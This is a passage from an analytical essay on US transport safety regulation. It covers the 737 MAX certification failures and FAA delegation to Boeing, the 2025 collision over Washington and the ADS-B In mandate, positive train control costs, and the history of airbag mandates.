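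Better maintenance or a better response from the pilots might have saved either plane, as the third pilot had saved the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed, but that does not excuse a design that depended on such luck. Some people blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But its captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, its first officer had more than 4,200, and the Ethiopian captain had over 5,500.

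Foreign airlines operated both flights, so neither crash counts in US accident rates. US airlines can therefore have a good safety record despite a serious failure in how the FAA approves aircraft.

### Why the threat of losses did not stop Boeing

Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines that could not fly their planes. That cost is far more than airlines usually lose after a crash, and the self-interest argument implies that Boeing should have taken great care to avoid it.

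The possible saving was much smaller but easier to foresee. Avoiding the Southwest penalty was worth $200 million to $391 million, or about 1–2% of $18 billion. Even if simulator training would certainly have prevented both crashes, skipping it would have looked profitable to anyone who put the chance of such a disaster below 1%.

There is no evidence that anyone at Boeing made that calculation. The chief project engineer, who approved the stronger MCAS, said he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. Like the airline maintenance chief in Savage's example, he did not understand the danger of his decision, so the prospect of ruin could not influence it.

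Boeing also gave the chief project engineer stock options after the first flight for keeping to schedule, and its technical pilots won a company award for their work on a training course that did not require a simulator. In June 2018 a factory supervisor warned that pressure to build planes faster was harming quality and safety. He later testified that he had told a manager the military would stop production over such problems, and that the manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization".

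Boeing did act on some dangers. In May 2017 it stopped all MAX test flights when its engine supplier warned of possibly defective parts, although the first delivery was days away. That danger was easy to recognize, and the delay was short. Admitting that MCAS needed more attention, however, could have forced Boeing to break a promise on which it had based its sales.

Boeing's customers also had limited power to punish it, because few other companies sold large jets. In July 2026, the head of Boeing's commercial airplane unit said that "demand is not our issue" (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*).

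### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that without it, the FAA would have to hire many of the manufacturers' engineers or make the companies wait much longer for approvals. The agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

They can also point out that airliners became much safer in the decades before the MAX, while company engineers were helping approve them. This is good evidence that delegation can work. It is weaker evidence for the ODA program, because the program dates only from 2005 and many of the jets in service during those safe years were older designs.

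More work by FAA staff would not necessarily have exposed the flaw in MCAS. In 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries caught fire on two of the planes. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the gap.

The representatives at Boeing, by contrast, did notice a problem with MCAS. One asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect it, and one raised similar concerns in 2016. Delegation had put people where they could spot the problem, but their concerns did not reach the FAA. This suggests that requiring companies to disclose such concerns and protect the people who raise them would be better than abolishing delegation.

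But disclosure helps only if the FAA acts on it. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one over lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% said the agency delegated too much. In the division that certifies aircraft, 54% objected to how it delegated work, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

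### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. It also gives the FAA a say in who joins a company's ODA unit. Before delegating work on a critical system, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. These measures address the main failures of the MAX, including the unreported redesign and the four-second assumption.

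Two findings soon gave reason to doubt that new rules would be enough. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was then deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, so both it and Boeing should have been especially careful. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General said it was not clear that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

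The approval of the MAX 7, a shorter version of the plane, gives some evidence of a change. The FAA (2026) certified it on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review. The agency says it did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and human factors (how people interact with equipment). The FAA required changes to the flight-control software and the crew alerts. Boeing also had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

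### A missing panel and a limit on production

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair and closed it without refitting the four bolts that hold it in place.

This was a failure in manufacturing rather than design, and it can't be blamed on delegating the final approval. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA inspectors had certified the Alaska plane themselves, but they could not see that bolts were missing behind the cabin wall. Someone had to check the work while the panel was open, or at least notice that there was no record of the job, to catch the mistake.

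The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX jets a month, a restriction that Catchpole and Shepardson call unprecedented. The cap gave Boeing a much stronger incentive than the $12 million settlement, because the company could not increase output until it satisfied the agency. It also reduced the pressure to build planes faster than the factory could manage.

### What the FAA had given back by late 2026

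The FAA has since returned much of Boeing's freedom in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 jets in alternating weeks |
| Later in 2025 | The monthly cap on MAX production rises to 42 |
| May 2026 | The FAA supports an increase to 47 |
| July 2026 | Boeing regains the power to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 jets |
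| August 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 7 |
| October 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version |
| November 2026 | The FAA adds the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington |

The power Boeing regained in July covers individual aircraft and does not let the company approve the design of a new model (Airways Magazine). The FAA (2026) based its decision on eight months of data from the alternating weeks, in which it found similar production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates.

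That comparison is sensible, but if both groups of inspectors miss the same hidden defects, their results will match even when the planes are badly built. The Alaska panel was that sort of defect. The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors, who will remain at Boeing's factories, can now spend more time watching earlier stages of production. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, so it will have to decide whether to renew it again in 2028.

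FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the rules (*FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, Shepardson, 2026). Collaboration helped reduce airline accidents after 1998, but it also led FAA inspectors to let Southwest fly planes with overdue checks.

For now, Boeing's factories limit production more than the FAA does. The company's 737 deliveries totaled 367 in the first nine months of 2026, or about 41 a month, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). Boeing doesn't expect to show that it can sustain 47 a month until 2027, partly because wing production has lagged. It then wants to reach 52 a month in the second half of that year.

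The agency still has some leverage over that increase. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing cannot deliver 737s from the new Everett line until it completes an FAA audit. If the auditors find serious problems, the FAA will have to choose between holding up planes that airlines are waiting for and trusting Boeing to fix the problems while production speeds up.

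## The 2025 collision over Washington: when the regulator does not act

The FAA regulates manufacturers and airlines, but it runs air traffic control itself. On January 29, 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB listed the FAA's decisions first among the causes. It also found that cockpit equipment it had wanted since 2008 could have given both crews more warning.

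### The collision

PSA Airlines was flying the jet from Wichita as American Airlines Flight 5342. In *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) gave the Senate the board's analysis of the collision. The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant crossing Route 4, a helicopter route along the east bank of the Potomac River.

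The Army crew was flying south on Route 4 with night vision goggles for a pilot's annual evaluation. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told them about the jet, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots take responsibility for avoiding an aircraft they can see. Several planes lined up ahead of him appeared as points of light, and he had probably picked out the wrong one.

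About 17 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot limit for helicopters on that part of Route 4. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have thought they were under the limit. But the route was unsafe even at the limit, because a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the east bank had only about 75 feet of clearance below a plane descending to runway 33.

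The board found nothing wrong with the jet, and its pilots were qualified and probably well rested. The collision counts as a Part 121 accident, but it reveals little about how carefully PSA maintained its planes or trained its crews.

### What the FAA knew

A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. Controllers at the airport's tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation from senior management. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used such markings for hazards on the ground. The FAA's rules required annual reviews of the route chart, but the agency could not show the NTSB that it had done any.

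The agency also had data, or access to data, that showed the danger:

| Source | Period | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data for Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters between helicopters and airplanes within 1,000 feet, and 348 within 500 feet |
| Airline pilots' reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport |
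| Flight tracks on the northern part of Route 4 | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 helicopter flights went above the altitude limit |

Before the collision, the FAA had not used its radar data to count close encounters. Its automatic system for flagging risky events produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of the events as a near midair collision.

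Nobody else had all the data. PSA received pilots' reports and some cockpit data through the industry's shared system, but not the radar data. Pooling data had helped airlines solve the problem of false terrain warnings, but the Army, the most important operator in this case, did not take part in the system and did not know how often its helicopters were setting off alarms in airliners.

The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 in March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, and needed no new technology to do so. Police and other public safety helicopters did need another way through, but the FAA should have designed one rather than ignore the proposal for more than a decade.

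### Why the tower relied on pilots' eyes

The standard rule in this airspace requires 1.5 miles of horizontal separation or 500 feet of vertical separation between helicopters and airliners. Visual separation, an exception to this rule, has no minimum distance, and the tower used it routinely. Without it, controllers would often have had to hold helicopters back or tell airliners to abandon their landings.

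Pilots are not good at spotting other aircraft in time. Homendy's testimony cites a model based on test flights in which two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight. The chance that a pilot has seen the other plane reaches 85% only 12 seconds before a collision. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windshield, which makes it harder to notice. At Washington, city lights also hid both aircraft.

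The pressure to keep traffic moving came partly from the airlines, which bunched their flights around the middle of each two-hour period. A federal rule limits flights at New York's LaGuardia Airport in each half hour, but no such rule applied at Washington. Self-interest made flying less safe here, because an airline gains from a popular departure time while controllers take on the extra work and everyone in the air nearby takes on the extra risk.

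In 2023 the FAA facility that handles approaches to the airport asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". Controllers coped by asking some pilots to switch to runway 33, as they did with Flight 5342.

That night one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies about 90 seconds before the collision. The tower had enough staff to split the job, but the supervisor, who had been working for more than four hours, had not done so. Under a union agreement, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement does not cover supervisors.

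An automatic alarm warned the controller of the conflict. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but he should have warned both crews and told them how to turn, climb or descend. Researchers have estimated that 81–87% of such alarms are nuisance alarms, which may lead controllers not to treat them as urgent.

The Army was also at fault. It had no program for analyzing its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that they often flew too high. The brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near collisions around the airport. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. An airline typically employs several people full time on that work. Flight 5342 operated under the strictest civil rules, but the Army, which flew in the same airspace, did not have to meet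 them.

### What ADS-B In would have added

Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position to controllers and other aircraft. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts, shows nearby traffic on a cockpit display and can sound an alert. No rule required either aircraft in the collision to have ADS-B In.

The jet did have an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders. It first warns the crew of traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. TCAS doesn't give these instructions to a descending plane below 900 feet above the ground, because they would cause unnecessary maneuvers during normal landings. The crew of Flight 5342 therefore heard only "Traffic, traffic". Under their airline's procedures, they were to look for the other aircraft but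 not to maneuver on that warning alone.

The NTSB simulated what ADS-B In would have provided. NTSB's *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2026) gives these times before impact:

| | Actual warning | Warning with ADS-B In |
|---|---|---|
| Jet | 19.5 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Helicopter | None | 48 seconds |

According to the board's written analysis, the jet's actual warning came 19.2 seconds before the collision. The first simulated alert would also have directed the crew to look straight ahead and low for an aircraft three miles away and descending. A second alert would have followed 35 seconds before the collision.

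Homendy has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In. The board wrote more cautiously in its findings that better information could have let the jet's crew act earlier. The pilots would still have had to find a dim helicopter against the city lights while lining up with the runway. The jet would also have needed the helicopter's position, which the helicopter was not broadcasting. Its transponder had the wrong settings, probably since the Army installed it in 2023. The 59-second warning would therefore have depended on the jet getting the position another way, such as from radar data relayed from the ground.

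Both of the helicopter's pilots already had a basic form of ADS-B In, on tablets that could display traffic. The 48-second figure comes from a simulation of the app on those tablets. But other Army pilots said they rarely looked at their tablets while flying low on these routes. The helicopter's crew could not have heard an alert either, because their helmets were not connected to the tablets.

In other simulations, a successor to TCAS that also uses ADS-B In cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90% when it could give the jet orders down to 300 feet. Its present limits do not allow orders that low. Telling pilots what to do at low altitude may therefore prevent more collisions than showing them where the traffic is, provided the system does not give too many false orders during landings.

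### Decades of recommendations

In 1969 an Allegheny Airlines jet and a small private plane collided near Shelbyville, Indiana, killing 83 people. The NTSB then asked the FAA to develop a collision-avoidance system and put it in all civil aircraft. TCAS arrived two decades later, after Congress ordered the FAA to require it. Some of that time went into developing equipment that did not exist in 1969, so the FAA's reluctance explains only part of the delay.

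The lack of an ADS-B In requirement is harder to excuse because the technology was available much earlier. The FAA began trials in Alaska in 1999, and controllers there started using ADS-B in 2001, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. The agency's proposal for a national rule, in the Federal Register (2007), was mainly meant to help controllers track a growing number of aircraft. The final rule came out in 2010 and took effect in 2020. It required aircraft to broadcast their positions but not to receive those of other aircraft.

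Accounts differ on when the NTSB first called for ADS-B In. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) reports Homendy saying that the board had recommended ADS-B In 17 times since 2006. A 2008 start is better documented, because the board's own analysis of the legislation dates its position to that year and Homendy's Senate testimony quotes a 2008 statement urging rapid adoption.

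After two air tour planes collided at Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the board asked the FAA to require ADS-B In for air tours in busy areas. It pressed the agency again in 2023, noting that passengers on Part 135 flights had no such protection. The FAA answered in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate. Two months later the jet and the helicopter collided over the Potomac. A Part 135 rule would not have applied to a Part 121 jet or an Army helicopter, so that refusal did not cause the crash. A general requirement adopted after 2008 could have covered the jet.

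### Who bought it, and who objected

American Airlines has fitted ADS-B In to all 300-plus of its Airbus A321s, although no rule required it. This is good evidence for the self-interest argument. But the regional jet that PSA flew under American's name did not have it. Some other airlines have put it in newer planes, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026), and private pilots often carry portable receivers.

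The gaps are to be expected if the argument for regulation is right, especially because a receiver also protects the people in the other aircraft, and the buyer has less reason to pay for their safety.

Opponents of a mandate argued that it would cost too much, that the technology was not ready and that the danger was specific to Washington. According to AVweb, some lawmakers called ADS-B In an "emerging technology", though American's use of it on its A321s is fairly good evidence against that. Private owners' concerns included privacy and the possibility that airports would use the broadcasts to charge them fees. The armed forces did not want to reveal the positions of sensitive flights. That is a reasonable concern about broadcasting, but much less so about receiving, since a receiver does not have to reveal the aircraft's position.

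The Eno Center puts the cost of a receiver and display at $1,500 to $3,000. Homendy told the Senate that a pilot who already has a tablet and headset needs only a receiver costing a few hundred dollars. A system built into an airliner's cockpit will presumably cost more.

The NTSB counts 281 deaths in midair collisions and losses of separation since 2008, 214 of them in cases other than the Washington collision. If ADS-B In had prevented a third of those 214, the benefit at today's $14.2 million per life would be about $1 billion, enough to pay for more than 330,000 installations at $3,000 each. The one-third is only an assumption, but by this estimate basic receivers may have been worth requiring even before January 2025.

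The Eno Center cites a popular but much weaker piece of evidence, a study of 2013 to 2017 in which aircraft with ADS-B In had 53% fewer accidents and 89% fewer fatal ones, relative to how much they flew. Traffic alerts cannot explain differences that large, because preventing every collision would cut accidents by only about 1%. The NTSB has investigated about 12 midair collisions and losses of separation a year since 2008, while US civil aviation had 1,201 accidents in 2024. Owners who buy the equipment probably also have newer planes or fly more carefully.

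### The ROTOR and ALERT Acts

Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell led the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must use ADS-B Out. The Senate passed it, but it failed in the House in early 2026. House members had a rival bill, the ALERT Act. In a letter that February, the NTSB objected that this bill fell short of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In.

According to an NTSB analysis, the ALERT Act required equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B In, which need not mean that it was working. For most aircraft without turbine engines, the requirement applied only around the busier airports. A rulemaking committee would work out the details, and the FAA would have to adopt its recommendations. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Says ALERT Act Falls Short of Safety Goals* reports that the committee would include manufacturers and airlines, so the companies that had to buy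 the equipment would help decide what to require.

The ALERT Act covered more subjects than the ROTOR Act, and the board approved of some of them, including tighter limits on flights at Washington. The House later passed its own bill, which tried to address all 50 of the board's recommendations. Negotiations with the Senate began in the spring.

The FAA's position was unclear. A senior FAA air traffic official had told the NTSB's investigative hearing that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In. But *NTSB must speak quantitative data to FAA* (Pope, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Homendy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford disagreed over the requirement at a private meeting in May 2026.

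In November, negotiators settled the terms for civil aircraft but not for the military, according to Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. They announced a full agreement on December 7. It keeps the ROTOR Act's name and its broad requirement:

- Civil and military aircraft that must use ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In, except for some special and experimental aircraft.
- Larger passenger planes would need a system built into the cockpit. Some other aircraft could use portable devices, according to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*.
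- The deadline would be December 31, 2031. Some operators of existing aircraft could get up to two more years to install a built-in system.
- Routine and training flights would no longer qualify for the military's exemption from broadcasting. Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that auditors would check how agencies use what remains of it.

On December 8, IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reported that Congress had not yet passed the agreement. Its sponsors expected to include it in a large year-end package, possibly within days.

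If it passes, the main deadline will fall almost seven years after the collision and 23 years after the NTSB's 2008 statement. Allowing portable devices makes the rule much cheaper for private owners, and is sensible if the pilot can hear the alert. The Army tablets show why pilots need to hear it.

### Can the FAA police its own controllers?

The FAA cannot punish its own air traffic organization as it would an airline. Taxpayers would both pay and receive any fine, and shutting the organization down would ground the airlines. Market pressure is also weak, because air traffic control has no competitor that could take its customers after a crash.

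The FAA recognized part of this problem in 2004, when it set up a separate office to oversee its air traffic organization. But that office was still inside the FAA, and it did not get Route 4 moved. The air traffic organization also had a safety management system like those the FAA requires of airlines, but the board found that the system failed to identify and deal with the risk of a collision. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

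After the crash, the FAA was slower to decide on drug and alcohol testing for its own employees than federal guidance expects airlines to be. Under that guidance, an airline's supervisor on the scene should decide promptly whether employees need tests. The FAA took almost three and a half hours to decide whether to test its controllers, and by then they had gone home. It tested them for drugs 18 to 20 hours after the collision, although the target was four hours, and never tested them for alcohol. The NTSB found no evidence that any of them was impaired, but it concluded that the FAA had violated the Department of Transportation's requirements.

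One remedy would be to move air traffic control into a separate organization and leave the FAA to regulate it. The FAA could then penalize the operator without punishing itself, and it would have less reason to defend old decisions about routes. But separation alone would not be enough, since the FAA missed the danger of MCAS even though Boeing was a separate company. A separate operator might also face the same pressure from airlines to handle more flights.

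The FAA, by contrast, announced a single safety management system for the whole agency in December 2025. This could help if its offices had simply failed to share what they knew, but it is less likely to help where managers knew about a problem and chose not to act, as with Route 4.

The NTSB is an independent check, but it can only make recommendations. Daleo reports that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the collision were still open in December 2026. Many of them take time to carry out, so this does not yet show that the FAA and the Army are ignoring them. Congress can compel the FAA to act, but it acted on both TCAS and ADS-B In only after years of delay and many deaths.

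The December agreement would add an expert panel to evaluate how the FAA manages safety. The panel may find new problems, but the tower's controllers had already identified the problem with Route 4. Congress could also require the FAA to respond publicly, by a fixed date, to proposals like the one to move the route. Had this rule been in place, the agency would have had to explain years before the collision why Route 4 should stay where it was.

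## Train control and airbags: safety mandates in rail and cars

Congress has also required railroads and carmakers to install safety equipment they had been slow to adopt. The government expected automatic train braking to cost about 20 times as much as it would save. Airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives at a reasonable cost, although early designs killed some occupants.

### How positive train control stops a train

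Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the engineer is about to pass a stop signal or exceed a speed limit. Equipment along the track sends the train's location, speed limit and permitted travel distance to a computer on the locomotive. The computer keeps recalculating the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the slope and curve of the track. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), the system first warns the engineer. If the engineer does not respond in time, it applies the brakes, and nobody can release them until the train has stopped.

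The computer must act early because trains take so long to stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose braking slows a train by two-thirds of a mile per hour each second. From 60 mph, the train needs 90 seconds and three-quarters of a mile to stop, so braking that starts at the red signal comes far too late. From 30 mph, it would need a quarter of that distance.

### Nearly four decades of recommendations

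In 1922 the federal rail regulator ordered 49 railroads to install earlier automatic systems on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The regulator later let railroads remove many such systems as passenger traffic declined after World War II.

In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In response, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration, the FAA's counterpart for railroads, to study automatic train control in 1970 and to require it in 1987. By 2019 the board had investigated more than 150 accidents since Darien that the technology could have prevented. Those accidents killed nearly 300 people and injured about 6,700, according to METRO Magazine.

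The railroad administration repeatedly concluded that the safety benefits were too small to justify the cost. It spent about $40 million on prototypes and hoped that railroads would adopt the technology voluntarily. Amtrak put a system into service in Michigan in 2001, and BNSF won approval in 2006 to use one on 35 sections of its network. But *Positive Train Control Systems* (Roskind 2009), the agency's economic analysis, attributes the very slow pace of the railroads' plans to a lack of money.

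The Independent reports that industry lobbying delayed the system for decades. Lobbying may well have mattered, but the regulator gave the same reason for waiting in its own analysis. The railroads also faced a coordination problem. Passenger and freight trains often share track, so a commuter railroad that equipped its own trains would gain little safety unless the freight railroads equipped theirs too.

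### Chatsworth and the 2008 law

On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train. The collision killed 25 people and sent 102 to hospitals. The NTSB found that the commuter train's engineer had been texting and that positive train control would have prevented the crash.

President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act less than five weeks after the Chatsworth collision. The House had already passed a version in 2007, after a train collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine gas that killed nine people, but Chatsworth sped up the bill's passage. The economist Jerry Ellig found that the congressional hearings and committee reports contained no analysis of the causes of rail accidents, the alternatives or their costs and benefits.

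The law required positive train control by the end of 2015 on most lines with regular passenger service and on large railroads' busy main lines that carried toxic gases. Roskind estimated the effects over 20 years:

| | Future sums discounted at 7% | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $9.55 billion | $13.21 billion |
| Safety benefit | $0.44 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Cost per dollar of safety benefit | $22 | $20 |

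The agency acknowledged that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" but said the law left it no choice. This result, unlike the cargo-hold rule's, does not depend on the value of a statistical life. Valuing every death and injury five times as highly would raise the benefit at a 3% discount rate to only about $2.6 billion.

Preventing a rare disaster could change the result. If each life is valued at today's figure of $14.2 million, the mandate would have to prevent nearly 900 more deaths over the 20 years to close the gap. The worst train wreck in US history killed about 100 people, but a large chlorine leak in a city might kill many more. Supporters of the mandate would have to show that such a leak was likely enough to change the result.

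They could also point to benefits for the railroads. Roskind calculated that better-paced trains might save 5% of the large railroads' fuel, or $437.5 million a year, and that this and other business benefits could cover the cost within 20 to 25 years. The Chlorine Institute, a trade association with an interest in safer chlorine shipments, commissioned a study that concluded the agency had understated the net benefits by more than $12 billion, according to Progressive Railroading's *Chlorine Institute to FRA* (2010). But an executive of the freight railroad CSX, interviewed in Vantuono's *PTC* (2024), still described fuel savings as a potential benefit and said the equipment had raised maintenance costs.

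### Missed deadlines and what the system has achieved

Most railroads were not going to meet the 2015 deadline because they still had to test complicated software, obtain radio frequencies and make their systems work on each other's trains. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. In May 2015, seven months before the original deadline, an Amtrak train derailed at Philadelphia after entering a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, killing eight people. In December 2017, nearly two years after the original deadline, another speeding Amtrak train derailed at DuPont, Washington, on a line where train control was not yet working, killing three people.

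The Federal Railroad Administration announced on December 29, 2020, that positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required miles, according to its *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. AP's *Major Rail-Safety Technology Installed Before Deadline* (2020) put the cost at roughly $15 billion.

Nobody has yet measured how many lives positive train control has saved. CSX reports a "significant decrease" in signal violations and speeding but gives no figures. *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,598 US rail accidents from 2018 to 2022. The system was in effect in only 232 of them. Human error accounted for a smaller share of those accidents than of the others, and mechanical failure for a larger share. A working system should produce that pattern, but shares of accidents do not show whether the total fell. The Transportation Research Board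 began a study of the system's impact in December 2025.

The effect may be hard to find because collisions were already rare. Mainline collisions fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, according to *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (2021). The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors less regulation, attributes most of the improvement in rail safety to the partial economic deregulation of 1980, which let railroads consolidate routes and cut back on the hazardous switching of cars. The rail record, like the airline figures after 1978, shows that safety can improve under competition while safety rules stay in force.

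The danger persists in Canada, which has not required such systems across its network. Its train crews responded wrongly to signals about 35 times a year from 2004 to 2021. In March 2024 two commuter trains carrying 400 passengers stopped about 549 feet apart after one passed a stop signal, Progressive Railroading reported.

Positive train control very probably prevents some fatal crashes, but it was an expensive way to save lives. The US accidents that the NTSB investigated killed about six people a year. At Roskind's figure of about $900 million a year, preventing all those deaths would cost roughly $150 million each, before counting injuries and damage. In the ten years ending in 2016, 95% of the people killed on US railroads were trespassers or people at road crossings, whom the system does not protect, and 1% were passengers.

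### The 1966 vehicle safety law

Nearly 51,000 people died on US roads in 1966. The year before, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had accused carmakers of neglecting safety in favor of style and cost. General Motors had private detectives investigate Nader, and its president apologized to a Senate committee. Congress then passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. The first standards, for 1968 models, required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of impaling the driver.

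Carmakers had long believed that safety did not sell. Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts on its 1956 models, and Chevrolet outsold it. That was weak evidence, since people choose cars for many reasons, but it discouraged other companies from marketing safety.

The traffic death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Better roads, faster medical care and less drunk driving account for part of that decline, so it is weak evidence of the standards' effect, and airbags are a more specific test.

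### The fight over airbags

An airbag inflates within a fraction of a second when sensors detect a severe crash, cushioning the head and chest. In 1969, regulators proposed requiring automatic protection because most Americans did not wear seat belts. Carmakers objected to the cost and doubted the technology was ready. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, far fewer than it had planned.

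In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which fasten themselves. The Reagan administration canceled the order in 1981, arguing that manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in almost every car and that people would detach them.

State Farm and other insurers, which had a financial interest in fewer injuries, sued. They wanted a government rule, and did not try to replace the regulator as *Reason* had proposed for aviation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had acted arbitrarily. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the government should at least have considered requiring airbags. It also wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags.

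A new rule in 1984 phased in automatic protection, starting with 1987 models. It would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat-belt laws. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts over airbags. But airbags became popular, and by 1990 Chrysler had made driver airbags standard on its US-built cars. In 1991 Congress required front airbags for drivers and passengers in all 1998 cars and 1999 light trucks. Many buyers already wanted airbags by then, so the mandate's main effect was probably to spread them faster and to cheaper models.

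### Lives saved and children killed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the vehicle standards, estimates that front airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017. For 2017, it credited airbags with saving 2,790 lives and seat belts with saving 14,955. The agency starts with the number of people who died in crashes and calculates how many more would have died without the equipment. Its estimates include lives saved by airbags that carmakers would have installed anyway, so they don't show how many lives the mandate itself saved.

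John Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Air Bags by Seating Position* (1997) that driver airbags cost about $24,000 for each year of healthy life they saved, and passenger airbags about $61,000. Both figures compare well with the cost of many medical treatments.

Early airbags also killed people. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes that the victims should have survived. Most of the victims were children, and many of the others were short drivers who sat close to the wheel. Elisa Braver and colleagues found in 1997 that passenger airbags raised the risk of death in frontal crashes by 34% for children under 10.

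The government's test contributed to these deaths because it required airbags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, which took a powerful inflator. General Motors had warned regulators as early as 1969 that an inflating bag could kill a small child standing near the dashboard. In 1997 NHTSA changed the test so that carmakers could use weaker inflators, and in 2000 it required tests with dummies representing small women and children. The deaths then became rare. More than 80% of the people killed had been unbelted or wrongly restrained, but in the early years parents had no way of knowing that the front seat could be deadly for a child.

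### Telling buyers instead of forcing makers

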